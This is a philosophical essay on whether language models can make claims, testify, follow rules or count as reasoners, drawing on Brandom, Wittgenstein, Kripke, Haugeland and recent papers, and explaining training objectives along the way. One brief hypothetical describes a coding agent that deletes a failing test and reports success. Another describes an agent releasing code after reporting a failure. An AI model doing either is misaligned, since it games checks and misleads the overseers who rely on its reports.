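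These reasons need not include a complete explanation of how the program works. They say it may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has observed over time that the machine is reliable. They are therefore more tolerant of opaque systems than Heinrichs and Knell, who doubted that a doctor could take responsibility for such a system's output.

However, someone can accept responsibility for a claim without having reasons for it. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich 2026) gives the example of a citizen who asks a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. A company director might announce that he stands behind whatever the chatbot answers, and might even pay damages if it was wrong, but the citizen still wouldn't know what the answer was based on. Jülich wants such a system to answer yes or no only if it can present grounds that an auditor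 can check and the public can contest. The citizen could then accept a committee's finding that payments bought favourable lease terms, but still ask the institution responsible why it set the threshold for a serious case at $500,000.

Sometimes an institution makes someone answer for a machine even though she is unwilling to vouch for it or doesn't know how it reached its results. A housing officer, for example, might have to sign three hundred automated refusals a day. Sparrow and Flenady think it may be unjust to hold her responsible for claims that she never made and could not have defended. The injustice is much less obvious when an organisation chose to rely on the machine. In a case reported in Sidley's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), the US government had chosen to rely on a language model, and the court refused to let it distance itself from the model's output about research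 grants.

### The common-law model

Sparrow and Flenady think the community decides who is suitable to vouch for a machine, so offering to do it is not enough. They think this happens in roughly the way that judges develop the common law, which is Brandom's favourite model of how norms change. A judge who decides a case also determines what the rule is, but she answers to past decisions and to future judges, who may reject her ruling if she departed from precedent without justifying it. Similarly, doctors may accept a hospital physicist's word about a scanner because of her training, membership of a professional body and record of good judgement. Sparrow and Flenady admit that this is somewhat circular, since she shows she is reliable by giving reasons, and others must decide whether those reasons are any good.

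The community can always change its mind. If the scanner turns out to miss tumours in one group of patients, doctors may stop relying on it for those patients, or altogether. This is why Sparrow and Flenady say that people can plaster over the testimony gap but never fill it.

The community has to consider more than accuracy. Suppose the police treat a program's predictions as grounds for arresting members of a minority that they have over-policed for years. Experts may be able to show that the program is reliable, but Sparrow and Flenady deny that this settles whether the police should keep using it. People also need to ask what the police do with the predictions and how they have treated the minority in the past.

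People come to trust machines in a less orderly way than the comparison with judges suggests. A judge gives her reasons, so a later judge can say where she went wrong. People often start relying on a chatbot because it is on their phones, without anyone deciding that they may. So the common-law model is more convincing as advice than as a description. A community also cannot make a machine reliable by agreeing to trust it. Sparrow and Flenady accept this, since they say a community may later find that its reliance was irresponsible.

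### AI tutors and the charge of bullshit

In *Cut the bullshit*, Flenady and Sparrow (2025) call it perverse to make students responsible for checking what AI tutors tell them, because students need a tutor when they cannot yet judge claims in the subject for themselves. Many people who welcome AI tutors propose this arrangement, while conceding that the tutors make things up.

Flenady and Sparrow start from Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates complains that written words reach people who misunderstand them and that they always need their author to defend them. Flenady and Sparrow think universities have largely solved this problem by naming authors, so that a student who doubts a claim in a textbook knows whose it is, and by training readers to assess what they read. A chatbot's sentences have no author to defend them, and if chatbots replace human teachers, fewer students will learn to assess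 those sentences. They fear a vicious circle in which students who write for a machine lose interest in their subject and so check the machine even less. They acknowledge that the evidence so far on how AI affects students' engagement is mixed.

The title alludes to Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as talk by someone indifferent to whether it is true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied this definition to ChatGPT in 2024. Flenady and Sparrow agree that developers design such systems to produce convincing text, not to represent the world truthfully. On this view even an accurate answer is bullshit, just as a salesman's true statement is bullshit if he would have made it even if it were false.

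Plate and Hutson (2025) replied in the same journal with *The intellectual bankruptcy of anti-AI academic alarmism*. They object that Frankfurt's concept is about human intent, whereas generative AI is statistical and "accuracy-driven". They also argue that people have learned for centuries from tools that are not agents, and that large, impersonal universities rarely offer the close teacher-student relationship that Flenady and Sparrow compare the chatbot with.

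Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, argues against Hicks and his colleagues that a bullshitter must have some ulterior motive. An actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to the truth of his lines, but he has no ulterior motive, so he isn't bullshitting. Routledge thinks the same is true of a chatbot. He adds that a chatbot can track the truth indirectly. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet it helps us find geographic north. In the same way, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the one that makes the sentence true. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, takes a middle view. A language model bullshits if it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, but with suitable guardrails it need not do so.

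The critics are right that the word "bullshit" fits chatbots badly, especially given Flenady and Sparrow's other views. A human bullshitter makes claims, and we can criticize him for not caring whether they are true. If a chatbot cannot make claims, it cannot make careless ones. Flenady and Sparrow cite the reply from Hicks and his colleagues that people designed chatbots to seem concerned with truth, but that is a criticism of the designers rather than the chatbots.

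Flenady and Sparrow's case against AI tutors would apply even to a chatbot that tracked the truth very well, because it would have no author to defend its sentences. Comparing it to a textbook, which isn't an agent either, does little to answer them, because the people who write textbooks are agents. A better reply uses their own account of vouching. A first-year student is poorly placed to vouch for an AI tutor, but her department could test it on the syllabus and answer to her for its mistakes, so she would no longer bear sole responsibility for what it taught her. She would still lack a teacher with whom she could share mutual accountability, which Flenady and Sparrow think is how students come to care about a discipline's standards.

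### What answering for a claim takes

Sparrow and Flenady move quickly from moral responsibility to responsibility for claims. Someone can deny that a drone could deserve prison for killing civilians and still accept that a language model could owe us a reason for saying that copper conducts electricity.

Mistakes in ordinary conversation usually have mild consequences. If Alice tells Bob that it will rain and it doesn't, he doesn't expect remorse. She loses her entitlement to the claim and ought to withdraw it. If she is wrong often enough, he will stop repeating her forecasts. Sparrow and Flenady themselves mention informally excluding speakers from later discussions as one way people hold them to account.

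*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), which concerns what AI systems say about their inner states, draws on Brandom for a similarly modest account of what assertion requires. On this account, a speaker must give reasons when challenged, update when shown to be wrong, and remain consistent. Something might do all of this without being able to suffer punishment. This is a serious objection to Sparrow and Flenady, though nobody seems to have published it.

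Proponents of this argument could reply that people also stop trusting a broken thermometer, and nobody thinks they are holding it to account. This is a fair point, and it shows that a speaker must be able to do something about her loss of entitlement. Alice can cite the forecast or take her words back, and a language model can do both within a conversation, but a thermometer can do neither. The model may still repeat the refuted claim to the next user. This is a good objection, but it concerns memory and consistency, which engineers may be able to improve, rather than remorse.

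So it matters why machines cannot be responsible. If the reason is that we cannot punish them, that supports a conclusion about blame, but not obviously one about claims. If the reason is that they have no mental states, as Johnson holds, the argument extends to claims, but a defender of machines will reject the premise.

### Children and people with dementia

The same step causes trouble with human speakers. A four-year-old tells her father that the cat has been sick on the stairs. A man with advanced dementia tells a nurse that he fell in the night and that his hip hurts. Neither is a full moral agent, and nobody would punish either of them for being mistaken, but both are plainly telling someone something. If only full moral agents can assert, then neither the father nor the nurse has heard a claim, and what they heard gives them no reason to believe anything until someone else vouches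 for it.

Philosophers have raised a similar difficulty for McDowell and for Donald Davidson, who held that only someone who can interpret other people's speech has thoughts. Both theories seem to imply that people with severe cognitive impairments lack thoughts or experiences that anyone who knows them would say they have. No one seems to have raised this objection to *The Testimony Gap* in print, but it applies there too.

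Sparrow and Flenady could say that responsibility comes in degrees. The father can ask which stairs, and his daughter can take him there. He is already holding her to her word in a small way, and teaching her to answer for more. But this reply doesn't cover the man with dementia. He may have forgotten the fall by the time the nurse asks about it, and he will not become more answerable as he gets older. The nurse should still believe him enough to examine his hip.

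Sparrow and Flenady's account of remorse gives them a better answer. The man's face shows that he is in pain, and the girl looks guilty when her father catches her in a fib. Both have the expressive bodies that Sparrow and Flenady think machines lack, so both could count as speakers while machines do not. But this answer works only if they are right about faces and bodies, and they wanted an argument that did not depend on that. The widely accepted premise that machines are not full moral agents would, on its own, lead them to exclude the man and the girl as well. To exclude only machines, they need their claim about faces and bodies, which they admit is controversial.

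### Evidence without testimony

One can also accept that machines never testify but hold that their outputs can still be useful. A tree makes no claims, but a botanist can learn its age by counting its rings. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) takes a similar position, holding that machines can transmit knowledge without being able to assert, though they do it differently from human speakers.

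Sparrow and Flenady sometimes write as if they had to reject this, saying that machines' "assertions" in themselves give us no reason for belief or action. Elsewhere they accept most of it. They describe a person who watches a machine's outputs over time, concludes that they track something, and forms beliefs on that basis. In *Cut the bullshit*, they expressly allow that a chatbot's outputs may play a role in justifying belief.

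Suppose a shipwrecked sailor finds a device that predicts storms, and nobody has vouched for it. Once it has been right forty times, he has an excellent reason to drag his boat up the beach when it predicts another. Sparrow and Flenady can reply that he is now vouching for the device himself, but in that sense a botanist also vouches for the tree rings she uses as evidence. If vouching only means taking responsibility for one's own conclusions, then every kind of evidence requires it, not just the output of machines.

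The testimony gap narrows but does not disappear. When a person tells you something, you can leave some of the justification to her, but on Sparrow and Flenady's account you can never leave any of it to a machine. This matters most where people cannot easily check a machine's record. The sailor finds out whether each storm arrives, but someone who asks a chatbot about a politician's secret payments may never learn whether the answer was right.

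The law has trouble with this distinction too. Roth argues in *Machine Testimony* that courts force machines' outputs into existing categories, such as hearsay or the methods behind an expert's opinion, and so leave juries without all they need to assess a machine's credibility. Freiman (2024) proposes in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* a separate category, not modeled on human speakers, for conversational systems.

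### Stopping at a red light

In a footnote, Sparrow and Flenady consider machines that can trace the connections between concepts as well as people do. They note that ChatGPT could already report, at least sometimes, that a red thing is coloured and cannot also be green. But it could not stop when a traffic light turned red, and nobody could hold it responsible for failing to stop. They think this casts doubt on whether it has the concept of red at all. They similarly doubt that a two-year-old really means it when he announces a fire but stays where he is.

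Driverless cars stop at red lights. Sparrow and Flenady mention such cars in their introduction, and in 2026 driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities. The published replies seem to have ignored the footnote, and the taxis alone do not refute it. A car that stops at red lights may be responding to red just as the parrot does, without being able to infer anything from it. The ChatGPT that Sparrow and Flenady describe could draw the inferences but had no way to stop at a light. Answering them requires a single system that can both say what follows from a claim and act on it.

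Tool-using agents come closer. These are language models connected to other software so that they can run programs, send messages or change files. Suppose an agent tests some code, reports that the test has failed, and then holds back the release. It has acted on its own report, which for software is a fair equivalent of stopping at the light. Another agent might report the failure and release the code anyway. Sparrow and Flenady could take this as a sign that it did not mean what it said, as they would with a person. But then they should also take the first agent's behaviour as a sign that it did mean what it said.

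They could still make the footnote's other claim, that nobody can hold the machine responsible. If a driverless taxi runs a red light and hits someone, the victim will want compensation from a company, and improving the taxi's brakes will not change that. But this claim only repeats their premise about responsibility, and the machine's ability to act no longer gives that premise any extra support.

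Stopping at red lights was in any case a doubtful test of whether someone has the concept of red. A woman who has never been able to move her legs may be unable to brake, but she can still know what a red light is and why drivers should stop for it. Stopping is evidence that a driver has this knowledge, but a driver could also have learned the habit without it. Whether a machine trained to stop could have the knowledge as well as the habit depends on what training can produce.

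## The argument from training, following a rule or matching a pattern

Someone who copies a grandmaster's moves out of a newspaper makes legal chess moves without following the rules of chess, which she may never have learned. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein emphasized this difference between following a rule and merely doing what it requires. Some critics of language models now use it to argue that training on text can only make a model match the patterns that reasoning leaves in people's writing. On their view, a model that matches these patterns does what the rules of reasoning require without following them, like the person copying chess moves.

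In Wittgenstein's best-known case, a teacher asks a pupil to keep adding two. The pupil continues correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil is puzzled, because he thought he was going on in the same way. Perhaps he took the instruction to mean "add two up to 1000, and four after that". Every number he wrote up to 1000 fits both this rule and the teacher's, so his early success did not show which rule he was following.

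### Two accounts that Brandom rejects

*Regulism* is Brandom's name for the view that a person follows a rule by consulting an explicit statement of it and then doing what it requires. But the pupil had an explicit statement, "add two", and still misapplied it. If applying a rule correctly always requires consulting another rule, he needs a second rule for how to apply "add two" after 1000, a third for how to apply the second, and so on without end. Sambrotta (2023) applies this regress to computers in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*. The programmers of older, symbolic AI hoped to write out every practical skill as explicit instructions. Sambrotta replies that no internal state of a machine, whether an instruction or a representation, can make it a rule-follower.

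*Regularism*, at the opposite extreme, identifies a rule with a regularity in behaviour, which leaves no room for error. If a man always writes "accommodate" with one m, his behaviour is perfectly regular, so on this view he has never misspelled the word. We think he has, because he ought to have written two. Brandom, in a remark Arai and Tsugawa quote, objects that such accounts may miss the distinction between "what is done and what is correct". They also leave open which regularity is the rule, since the pupil's first 500 numbers fit countless regularities.

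Brandom holds that people treat what others do as right or wrong long before anyone states a rule. Parents correct a child who says "I goed", though few could explain how English forms its past tenses. The norm is implicit in what they accept and what they correct.

### "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"

An article with this title uses Brandom's objection to regularism against language models. Mirco Sambrotta reports and defends its argument in his *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons*. He doesn't name the article's author in the text or the reference list, so his readers have only a sympathiser's version of the argument.

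The argument, as Sambrotta reports it, compares how children and language models learn. Children learn to speak among people who correct them and so treat them as answerable for what they say. Developers train a language model to give likely sequences of words a higher probability. They may later fine-tune it by training it further on selected examples or feedback, but the article holds that the norms guiding its learning remain statistical. A model therefore learns which words tend to occur together, whereas a speaker learns which claims commit her to which others. Sambrotta calls this a difference in quality, not just quantity, so more text would not remove it.

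Lo Presti (2020) describes a similar contrast in *Ethical Consequences of Autonomous AI*. If As are often followed by Bs, an A gives some support for expecting a B, and the strength of that support depends on how often the two have occurred together. But a speaker who makes a claim is committed to what follows from it under her community's norms, even if she never thinks of those consequences.

The contrast is real, but it doesn't by itself show that language models can't follow rules. Brandom's objection to regularism shows that regular behaviour is not *enough* for following a rule. Alice's answers to simple sums are regular too, and nobody concludes that she isn't adding. The article's conclusion also requires the premise that a model learns only statistics about words from its training.

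Some philosophers, such as Paul Horwich, deny that meaning is itself normative. Horwich explains a word's meaning by a regularity in its use, so if he is right, a model could mean something by "copper" without following any rule. *Use theory of meaning and generative AI* observes that generated text seems to satisfy the semantic and pragmatic constraints of language to a surprising degree. On Horwich's theory such observations bear directly on meaning, but they would not show that a model is obliged to give anyone a reason for what it says.

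### What training rewards

In the first stage of training, the model reads part of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The developer's software then compares this forecast with the token that actually came next and calculates a loss:

loss = −ln p

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the actual token. The loss is 0.105 if p is 0.9, and 2.303 if p is 0.1. The software adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average loss, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

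Nothing in this formula concerns truth or good inference. Arai and Tsugawa imagine replacing "Apples are red" with "Apples are rainbow-colored" throughout the training text, and expect the model would come to "believe" the new sentence. The article describes the reward at this stage correctly, since a model does better by predicting a common mistake than by predicting a truth hardly anyone has written down.

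However, what a training process rewards can differ from what it produces. Natural selection rewarded only survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that can do algebra. A model can memorize that "816" follows "48 × 17 =", but most products of large numbers appear nowhere in its training text. To predict those, it needs a way to multiply. So training a model only to predict words may produce one that can calculate, and only tests on unfamiliar problems will show whether it can.

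Later training uses other rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score, r, and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person will prefer answer a to answer b:

P(a over b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

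Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. In Arai and Tsugawa's account, the reward model's loss is again a negative logarithm, this time of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. With a difference of 2, the loss is 0.127 if the rater chose a and 2.127 if she chose b.

The developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores, subtracting a penalty from the score for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Without a restraint like this, a model may drift into odd text that happens to score well. If training has made an answer ten times as likely and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, that answer contributes 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, to the penalty.

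A critic can call all this statistical, since the reward model estimates how often people prefer one answer to another, but people often have reasons for their preferences. A rater who marks an answer down because its conclusion doesn't follow is applying a norm of inference. The reward model learns from her choice, but it also learns from the choice of a rater who marks the answer down for being too long.

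Developers also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or code that has to pass a set of tests. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets it right twice. Each correct attempt scores 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. One common version of the method compares each score with this average, which puts each correct attempt 0.75 above it and each wrong one 0.25 below. The software then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences.

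This reward doesn't depend on how often people have written an answer, so if most websites get a puzzle wrong, the popular answer gets no reward. The article's claim that the norms guiding the learning remain statistical therefore describes this kind of training poorly. A defender of the article could reply that a program that checks only the last line gives full marks to a lucky guess, and so does not reward good inference. That is true of many checkers, though a proof assistant, software that verifies every step of a formal proof, does reward valid steps. But no program can check in general whether someone has drawn the right conclusions from a coin's being copper, and everyday inferences like this matter most to Brandom.

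The commentary mistakenly lists Q-LoRA (quantized low-rank adapters) alongside human feedback and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, as a method that introduces "correction and alignment". Q-LoRA is a way to save memory during fine-tuning. The developer stores the original parameters at low precision, leaves them unchanged, and trains only some small added matrices. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, which has about 16.8 million entries, an adapter of rank 16 adds only 131,072 numbers to train. The developer can use Q-LoRA to train a model on corrected answers or on the complete works of Dickens, so its use does not show that the training involved any correction.

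### Does it matter how one learned?

The commentary calls practices of correction "constitutive" of the norms of language. Even if they are, it does not follow that every speaker must learn through correction. The rules of chess exist only because players hold one another to them, but a woman who taught herself from a book is bound by them as soon as she plays. Similarly, English could depend on people correcting each other even if some speakers were never corrected. Sellars's answer to the regress about observation suggests the same, since he allows Jones's early habits to become knowledge later.

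The way someone learned is often only a clue to what she can do. A child who has memorised her tables up to twelve and a child who has learned long multiplication will both say that 7 × 8 is 56. If we know how each was taught, we know to ask them for 13 × 17. But we find out which of them can multiply from their answers to such questions, and a child who had worked out the method by herself would also pass.

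A defender of the article could reply that rational standing is a status rather than an ability. People won't accept even a perfect forgery of a banknote once they know that the issuing authority didn't print it. If rational standing works the same way, a model might do everything a speaker does and still lack it because of its history.

This is the best case for thinking that history matters, but it is not enough for a Brandomian critic. A government could declare the forgeries legal tender without physically changing them. On Brandom's theory, statuses depend on people's attitudes to one another, so a model's standing would depend on whether it now took part in holding speakers to their claims and being held to its own. Its training might make that unlikely but could not rule it out.

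### Any finite record fits many rules

In 1982 Saul Kripke extended the puzzle about Wittgenstein's pupil to everyone. Suppose Alice has never added numbers as large as 57, and now says that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, she should have answered 5. All her past answers fit both rules, and any instruction she gave herself about what "plus" meant would need interpreting too.

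Everything a language model has written is compatible with many different rules, but Kripke's puzzle shows that the same is true of people. Anyone who concludes from this that the model isn't following a rule has to explain why a person is.

Followers of Wittgenstein, at least, don't think that looking inside a speaker explains what makes someone a follower of rules. Sambrotta takes his 2023 title from Wittgenstein's remark that if God had looked into our minds, he could not have seen there whom we were speaking of. He also cites Wittgenstein's doubts about studying people's brains to find out whether they can read, since researchers would first have to know who could read to tell which brain processes were relevant. This is a problem for the article that Sambrotta later defended, because if nothing in Alice's brain makes her a follower of rules, then the statistics inside a language model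 cannot be what stops it from being one.

Tinto (2026), in *Beyond Observable Performance*, also starts from Kripke and agrees that meaning rests on public norms, not on facts about inner states. Tinto argues that meeting the outward criteria is not sufficient for linguistic competence, and so rejects some philosophers' inference that a model which performs well enough understands what it writes. On Tinto's view, competence also requires participation, which the paper connects with whether others can sanction the speaker. This keeps Wittgenstein's view of the mind and denies models linguistic competence for a reason that does not depend on what statistics they contain.

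People and models still differ in practice. People who add small numbers correctly nearly always say 125 when asked for 68 + 57, so we rarely need to wonder about quus. We have less experience of how models handle new cases, and they sometimes fail at an easy problem after solving a hard one of the same kind. It may therefore be harder to find out which rule a model follows, but that is a reason for more testing, and people who disagree about whether models stand in the space of reasons can agree on the tests.

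### Arai and Tsugawa's contrary case

Arai and Tsugawa believe that the way language models learn supports an inferentialist account of them. Programmers of older AI systems wrote in the laws of logic by hand, and found it hard to represent material inferences, such as the step from "I have twenty dollars" to "I can buy a paperback priced at twenty dollars". Arai and Tsugawa think language models learn such steps directly from examples of their use.

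Brandom holds that people use logical words such as "if" to state inferences they could already make. Arai and Tsugawa see a parallel in language models, which learn whatever logic they have from ordinary text. They see another in how the models handle pronouns, since Brandom explains reference through links between expressions. In "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy", the language model BERT gives strong weight to "that" and "pig" when processing "it".

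Arai and Tsugawa also use language models to answer an old objection to inferentialism. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that if inferences fix meanings, a community that infers danger from brown cows makes danger part of the meaning of "brown cow". But danger isn't part of the meaning of "brown" or "cow", and whether brown cows are dangerous is a fact about cattle. Arai and Tsugawa reply that a model learns "All bachelors are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous" in the same way, and that nothing in its training text marks the first as true by meaning and the second as a fact about the world. They add that W. V. Quine had already questioned whether anyone could cleanly separate the two kinds of truth.

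This reply infers too much from the absence of labels. Quine may have been right, but unlabelled training data don't show that he was. Children don't hear labelled sentences either, yet they learn that a married bachelor is impossible while a placid brown cow is only surprising. Current models can usually explain that difference when asked.

Arai and Tsugawa concede several tensions in applying Brandom's theory to language models. Brandom's inferences run between whole propositions, whereas a network computes with continuous vectors (long lists of numbers). They call this a fundamental mismatch. Brandom picks out names by asking which substitutions preserve good inferences, but models don't find names that way. He treats assertion as the basic speech act, and it is unclear whether anything in a model separates asserting from greeting or asking. He also holds that the world has a conceptual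 structure, which is hard to reconcile with their picture of a text-only model as cut off from the world. They allow that models that also take images may fit his theory better, because he counts perception among the circumstances that give words their content.

They leave open what would justify calling a language model sapient, saying the question needs a separate investigation. But their argument weakens the article's claim that word statistics and inferential roles are unrelated.

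### Is a correction a sanction?

Arai and Tsugawa also link training to norms, arguing that negative feedback from raters acts as a form of normative "sanctioning" in Brandom's sense. If so, models have already had the kind of training that the article says they lack.

Brandom's simplest example of a sanction, in *Making It Explicit*, is a community that beats with sticks anyone who breaks one of its norms. Other sanctions change the offender's standing, as when he loses the right to attend a festival. A low score from a rater resembles the stick, since it makes the behaviour less likely in future. But the people with sticks treat the offender as having done something he ought not to do. A rater usually compares two pieces of text and picks the better one, without supposing that anybody has made a claim. She has to prefer one even if both recommend a dangerous dose of a drug.

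A program that checks sums has no attitude to anyone. Its programmers do hold that 816 is the right answer, and in that respect they resemble a teacher who lets a machine mark multiple-choice papers. But the teacher already treats her pupils as answerable for their answers, and the machine only saves her time. If nobody treats a model as answerable, automatic marking is no substitute for doing so.

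A correction can be a sanction, though, even if the learner has not yet undertaken a commitment. Parents correct a baby who calls the cat a dog long before the baby is committed to anything. If those corrections didn't count as sanctions, nobody could learn to make a first commitment. Parents treat the baby as though she were already bound by her words, and she eventually comes to be bound by them.

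Users sometimes do the same with a chatbot, telling it that it has contradicted itself and insisting that it say which claim it stands by. This usually doesn't change the network's parameters, but it is closer to a sanction than a rater's score is, because the user objects to a claim and demands that whoever made it correct it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes such exchanges as a division of labour, in which models produce candidate moves and human beings determine their normative standing. A baby's first words also depend on other people for their standing. This changes when she begins to correct others, and a model would likewise need to do its share of the assessing.

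In *AI assertion*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn set two separate requirements for an asserter. It must produce outputs whose function is to describe, and those it interacts with must be able to sanction it. They argue that models without fine-tuning fail the first requirement. Fine-tuning can change the function of a model's outputs, but that doesn't mean whoever fine-tuned it was holding it to what it said.

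Arai and Tsugawa's proposal also has trouble with error. They ground the correctness of a model's sentences in the feedback people give it. If most raters prefer flattering falsehoods, the model would then be correct to flatter them. This is still a form of regularism, based on regularities in what raters like. Arai and Tsugawa answer Brandom's objection by distinguishing two points of view. Members of a community see themselves as following norms, while an outsider can describe the same conduct as a set of dispositions. This distinction may explain how norms fit into the natural world, but it does not show that the model belongs to the community or that the raters could not all be wrong.

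In a 2023 paper, Sambrotta argues that a system can follow rules only if it can be held accountable. He begins with journal editors, including those of *Nature*, who refused to accept ChatGPT as an author because it cannot take responsibility for its output, but allowed that it might make scientific contributions. Sambrotta thinks these positions are inconsistent. He argues that understanding a claim requires being able to take responsibility for it, and that a system can learn to follow the rules of inference only if people can teach it by sanctioning its mistakes, and even by punishing them. He compares this to blaming a roommate who ate our leftovers or jailing people who evade taxes, where the aim is to stop them from doing it again.

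By that standard, training is a very effective sanction, since developers regularly use it to stop a model from repeating a mistake. But Sambrotta denies that present systems are responsible, because they cannot appreciate anything as a punishment or a reward, and he connects this with the worry that machines cannot suffer. His objection then no longer depends on what models learn from text, since a machine that made inferences flawlessly would still fail his test if it felt nothing when blamed.

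## The arguments from life, feeling and self-consciousness

Sambrotta's test depends on what a machine is as well as what it can do. Other philosophers also think a subject must meet some condition before it can have reasons at all. Depending on the philosopher, it must have something at stake, be alive, be aware of itself as judging, or be able to feel. If any of them is right, a machine could not enter the space of reasons just by getting better at argument.

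### Having something at stake

In *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), the philosopher John Haugeland complained about attempts to make computers understand ordinary text that "computers don't give a damn". He thought that readers often rely on their own sense of what matters. Suppose a woman in a story spends a week on a letter to her brother and then burns it. A reader who had never cared what other people thought of them might understand every sentence and still not see why she did this.

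It is less obvious why knowing that copper conducts electricity requires caring about anything. Haugeland addressed this kind of knowledge in a later essay, *Truth and Rule-Following* (1998). A chemist whose copper sample fails to conduct can't just record the result. She checks the meter, then checks whether the sample is really copper, and if the result holds up, she has to give up something she believed. Haugeland held that people do this because they are committed to getting things right, and he thought of that commitment as a way of living rather than a duty to other people. Brian Cantwell Smith built on Haugeland's work in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which calls what computers do "reckoning" and reserves "judgment" for thought that is committed to the world.

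This argument supports the requirement by explaining what caring does for a thinker. Someone who could happily leave a contradiction unresolved would not be taking either side of it to be true. But the argument shows only that a thinker must refuse to leave contradictions unresolved, not that the refusal has to feel like anything.

A coding agent that gets two incompatible test results may rerun the tests, suspect one of them and change its diagnosis. Haugeland could say that the programmers are the ones who care, and that the agent is carrying out their concern. That is convincing if the programmers wrote the list of checks, but less so if the agent worked out for itself which result to distrust. If the agent instead deletes the failing test and reports success, Haugeland's complaint that AI systems don't care looks right, since a chemist who threw away a sample because it gave an awkward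 result would show that she didn't care about copper.

An article in Communications of the ACM makes a similar argument about promises. Someone who makes a promise has a stake in what happens later, and she may have to repair a relationship if she breaks it. A language model can keep a record of who promised what. According to the article, it cannot yet take part in promising, because it lacks common sense about human concerns, a bodily presence in the world and any capacity to be affected emotionally when things break down. The word "yet" leaves open whether later machines could. Promises also suit this argument better than most speech acts, because keeping one often means giving something up, whereas Alice can tell Bob that it will rain without risking much.

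### Organisms and mechanisms

A stronger version of the argument requires the subject to be alive. Its defenders often start from the philosopher Hans Jonas's idea that a living thing has to keep doing something to go on existing. A bacterium that swims towards sugar would die without food, so the sugar is good for it. The temperature a thermostat controls matters to the people in the house, but nothing is good or bad for the thermostat. The enactive approach in cognitive science takes up this idea and treats thinking as part of how a living being keeps itself going.

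Birhane and McGann (2024) use the enactive approach to dispute claims about the linguistic abilities of language models. They reject the assumption that a natural language is a distinct and complete thing that data could capture. They see language as something people do with their bodies, together with others and at some risk, whereas current models have no body, do not participate and risk nothing. One of their examples is "algospeak", the coded vocabulary that people use on social media to get past automatic moderation, such as "unalive" for "kill". Users invent these words because they have something to lose. Birhane and McGann conclude that models in their present form cannot be linguistic agents in the way people are.

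Reto Gubelmann reaches a similar conclusion in *Large Language Models, Agency, and Why Speech Acts are Beyond Them (For Now)* (2024). He argues that using language, apart from some marginal uses, is a form of action, and that action requires intentions. On his view, only an autonomous organism can have intentions, and a language model is a mechanism that gets its purposes from outside.

Gubelmann calls his case partly Kantian, and Kant's comparison of a watch with an organism shows why someone might accept the last step. One wheel in a watch can move another but cannot produce it, and a broken watch does not mend itself. The watch has a purpose only because the watchmaker gave it one. A tree makes its own leaves, which keep the tree alive, so its parts exist for one another and not for a maker.

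Trees organise themselves but don't have intentions. Self-organisation is not enough for having intentions, then, and Gubelmann needs a reason to think it is necessary. The best reason available is that a mechanism's goals belong to whoever set them. But people also get many of their goals from others. A soldier ordered to hold a bridge intends to hold it, although the goal was his commander's, because he has made it his own and can work out what it requires. The two sides disagree about whether a machine could make a goal its own, and calling it a mechanism doesn't settle that question.

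The life requirement also does a poor job of identifying which beings have reasons. A bacterium has a great deal at stake but no reasons, and a hunger striker has reasons to act against her body's needs. Her ability to care about justice may well have developed from an animal's need for food, but a capacity can stop depending on the need it developed from. Suppose engineers gave a language model a battery that it had to keep charged or else stop for good. It would be strange if the model now had a reason to believe that copper conducts electricity, having had none the day before. Defenders of the requirement can reply that the need would have to shape all of the system's thinking, not just give it an extra task. They would then have to explain what this shaping adds to the system's understanding of copper.

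Enactive writers argue that needs make things good or bad for an organism. But the further claim that only a being with such needs can have reasons is mostly a generalisation from the reasoners we know, all of whom are alive. This claim is a good example of Leighton's observation, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, that theories built around human speakers often seem ill-suited to artificial systems.

How many machines the requirement excludes depends on what "alive" means. If it means having a biological metabolism, no electronic device will ever qualify. If it means having to maintain oneself, a robot that finds its own power and repairs its own parts might. Gubelmann takes the second view. He also thinks that the structure of current language models is a first step away from mere mechanism, and that agents which are neither human nor biological might one day use language.

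### Knowing that one judges

Kant gave a different reason for thinking that not everything that processes information can judge. If several people each think one word of a verse, nobody thinks the whole verse. Reasoning needs the same unity, because a single thinker must hold all the premises before anyone ought to draw the conclusion. Suppose Bob believes that the picnic is off if it rains, and Carol, who has never heard of the picnic, believes that it will rain. Neither of them yet has a reason to conclude that the picnic is off.

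Kant wrote that the "I think" must be able to accompany all of a person's representations, meaning that she must be able to recognise them as hers. For him, it was not enough that they were in fact together in one mind. If Alice finds that she believes both that the shop is open and that it is closed, she has to change her mind. But if it is Bob who believes that it is closed, she may only have to argue with him. To tell these situations apart, she needs some idea of which beliefs are her own.

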